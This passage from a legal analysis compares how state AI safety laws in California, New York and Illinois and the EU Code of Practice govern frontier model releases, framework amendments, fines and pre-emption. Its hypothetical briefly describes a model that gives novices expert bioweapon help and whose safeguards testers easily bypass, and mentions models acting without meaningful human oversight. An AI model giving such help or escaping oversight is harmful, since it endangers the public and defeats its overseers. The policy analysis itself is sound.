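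- In Illinois, the penalties are the same as in New York, but the duty to have a framework and comply with it begins only in 2028. From then on, an independent auditor must report each year whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe any material deviations. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Illinois's version is the most likely to expose a broken promise because of its annual audit. An auditor who compared the framework with the company's test records could find that the company never received the outside confirmation. By then, however, the model might have been on sale for months.

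A developer can also change the commitments in its framework before releasing a model. All three laws require it to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. They do not require anyone's approval, set a standard for the justification or impose a waiting period before the developer acts on the new version.

It is unclear whether the old promise binds the developer until it publishes the new version. The 30-day rule favours the developer, because it implies that a modification can exist before publication. So does the wording of the New York and Illinois laws, which penalise a breach of the developer's "own" framework rather than its published one. An attorney general could answer that the laws require a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. Leaving an abandoned promise on a website could also be a materially misleading statement about compliance,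 which all three laws prohibit unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A careful developer would therefore publish the change before relying on it.

Other limits matter more for the promises companies have actually made. A promise is enforceable under state law only if it is in the framework the company publishes under that law. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy outside that framework. OpenAI's framework for California only refers to its Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to "halt further development". It is debatable whether that reference makes the promise enforceable in California. If it does, the Attorney General could ask a court to decide what the promise means.

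The laws also define a frontier AI framework as a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a promise about political manipulation, for instance, might fall outside that definition.

Enforcement may discourage companies from making clear promises. A developer that writes "we will not release" takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by writing "we will consider whether to release". The laws require developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but not to promise to withhold a model. Publication offsets this a little, since journalists, customers and employees can see which company chose the weaker wording.

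### One dangerous model under each law

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has signed the Code and sells its models in the EU and all three states. In March 2028, when every duty in the three laws applies, it finishes testing a new model. The model gives novices expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people, and testers easily get past its safeguards. The company's risk committee concludes that the model is too dangerous to release, but the chief executive wants to release it anyway.

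| Rule | Is the release forbidden? | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| The EU Code | Yes, without a favourable determination | The developer must stop itself; the Commission could act under the AI Act |
| SB 1047, if it had become law | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | California's Attorney General, by a civil action |
| The RAISE Act as passed | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | New York's Attorney General, by seeking an injunction and up to $10 million |
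| SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework rules it out | California's Attorney General, by seeking a civil penalty |
| The amended RAISE Act | Only if the developer's framework rules it out | New York's Attorney General, by seeking up to $1 million for a first violation |
| SB 315 | Only if the developer's framework rules it out | Illinois's Attorney General, by seeking up to $1 million for a first violation |

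The risk committee's conclusion would have been strong evidence of an unreasonable risk under either of the two prohibitions, but under current laws it matters only if the framework gives it weight.

If the framework contains a promise to stop, the chief executive could amend it on 6 March and launch the model the next day. The public might not see the amended framework until 5 April. Under the Code, the AI Office would have to receive the amended Framework by 13 March, and the company would still need a favourable determination before launch.

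The state laws would make this manoeuvre embarrassing. On launch day, the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If the summary didn't disclose, at least in outline, that the model had failed the developer's own tests, the developer would risk a further penalty for a misleading statement. Many companies would cancel the launch rather than disclose the failure, but a determined one could go ahead.

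The fines are unlikely to stop the release. A penalty of $1 million is 0.005% of this company's annual revenue, and only 0.2% for a company at the $500 million threshold. Repeated violations cost more, but the New York and Illinois laws do not specify whether each day on the market counts as a new violation. Neither law lists an injunction among its penalties for breaching a framework. Both preserve remedies under other laws, so an attorney general could look for another statute that allows a court to block the release, though success would be far from certain.

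A member of the risk committee could warn the authorities. California and Illinois protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. A warning would give the Attorney General time to press the company before launch, but no new power to stop the launch.

For cyberattacks, the three current laws define catastrophic risk as harm from a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The risk that criminals will direct a model step by step falls outside that definition, so a framework written only to satisfy the statutes might omit it. The RAISE Act's original prohibition had much the same gap. But SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, and the Code requires signatories to consider offensive cyber capability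 whoever directs the model.

### Other bills and federal pre-emption

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), used a different incentive. The bill, as introduced, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

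The bill would therefore have given legal protection to a developer in Illinois that accepted the Code's withholding measure, but it would not itself have prohibited any release. The protection depended on agreeing to be bound by the measure rather than on complying with it. A signatory that released a model after determining that the model's risks were unacceptable might still have lost the protection, because a court could have found the decision reckless. SB 315, which Illinois did enact, contains no such protection.

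Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check developers' safety work. A bipartisan federal proposal, the "Great American AI Act", contains a similar idea (DLA Piper, 2026). The federal government would license and oversee these organisations, and large developers would have to hire them for audits. The proposal was still a discussion draft in July 2026.

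The federal government opposed separate state rules but had not displaced these laws by summer 2026. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Congress would have to pre-empt these laws or a court would have to strike them down. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* recorded no federal action as of 8 July 2026.

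Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models there as well as in the rest of the country. New York and Illinois also provide for future federal rules. New York's regulator may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.
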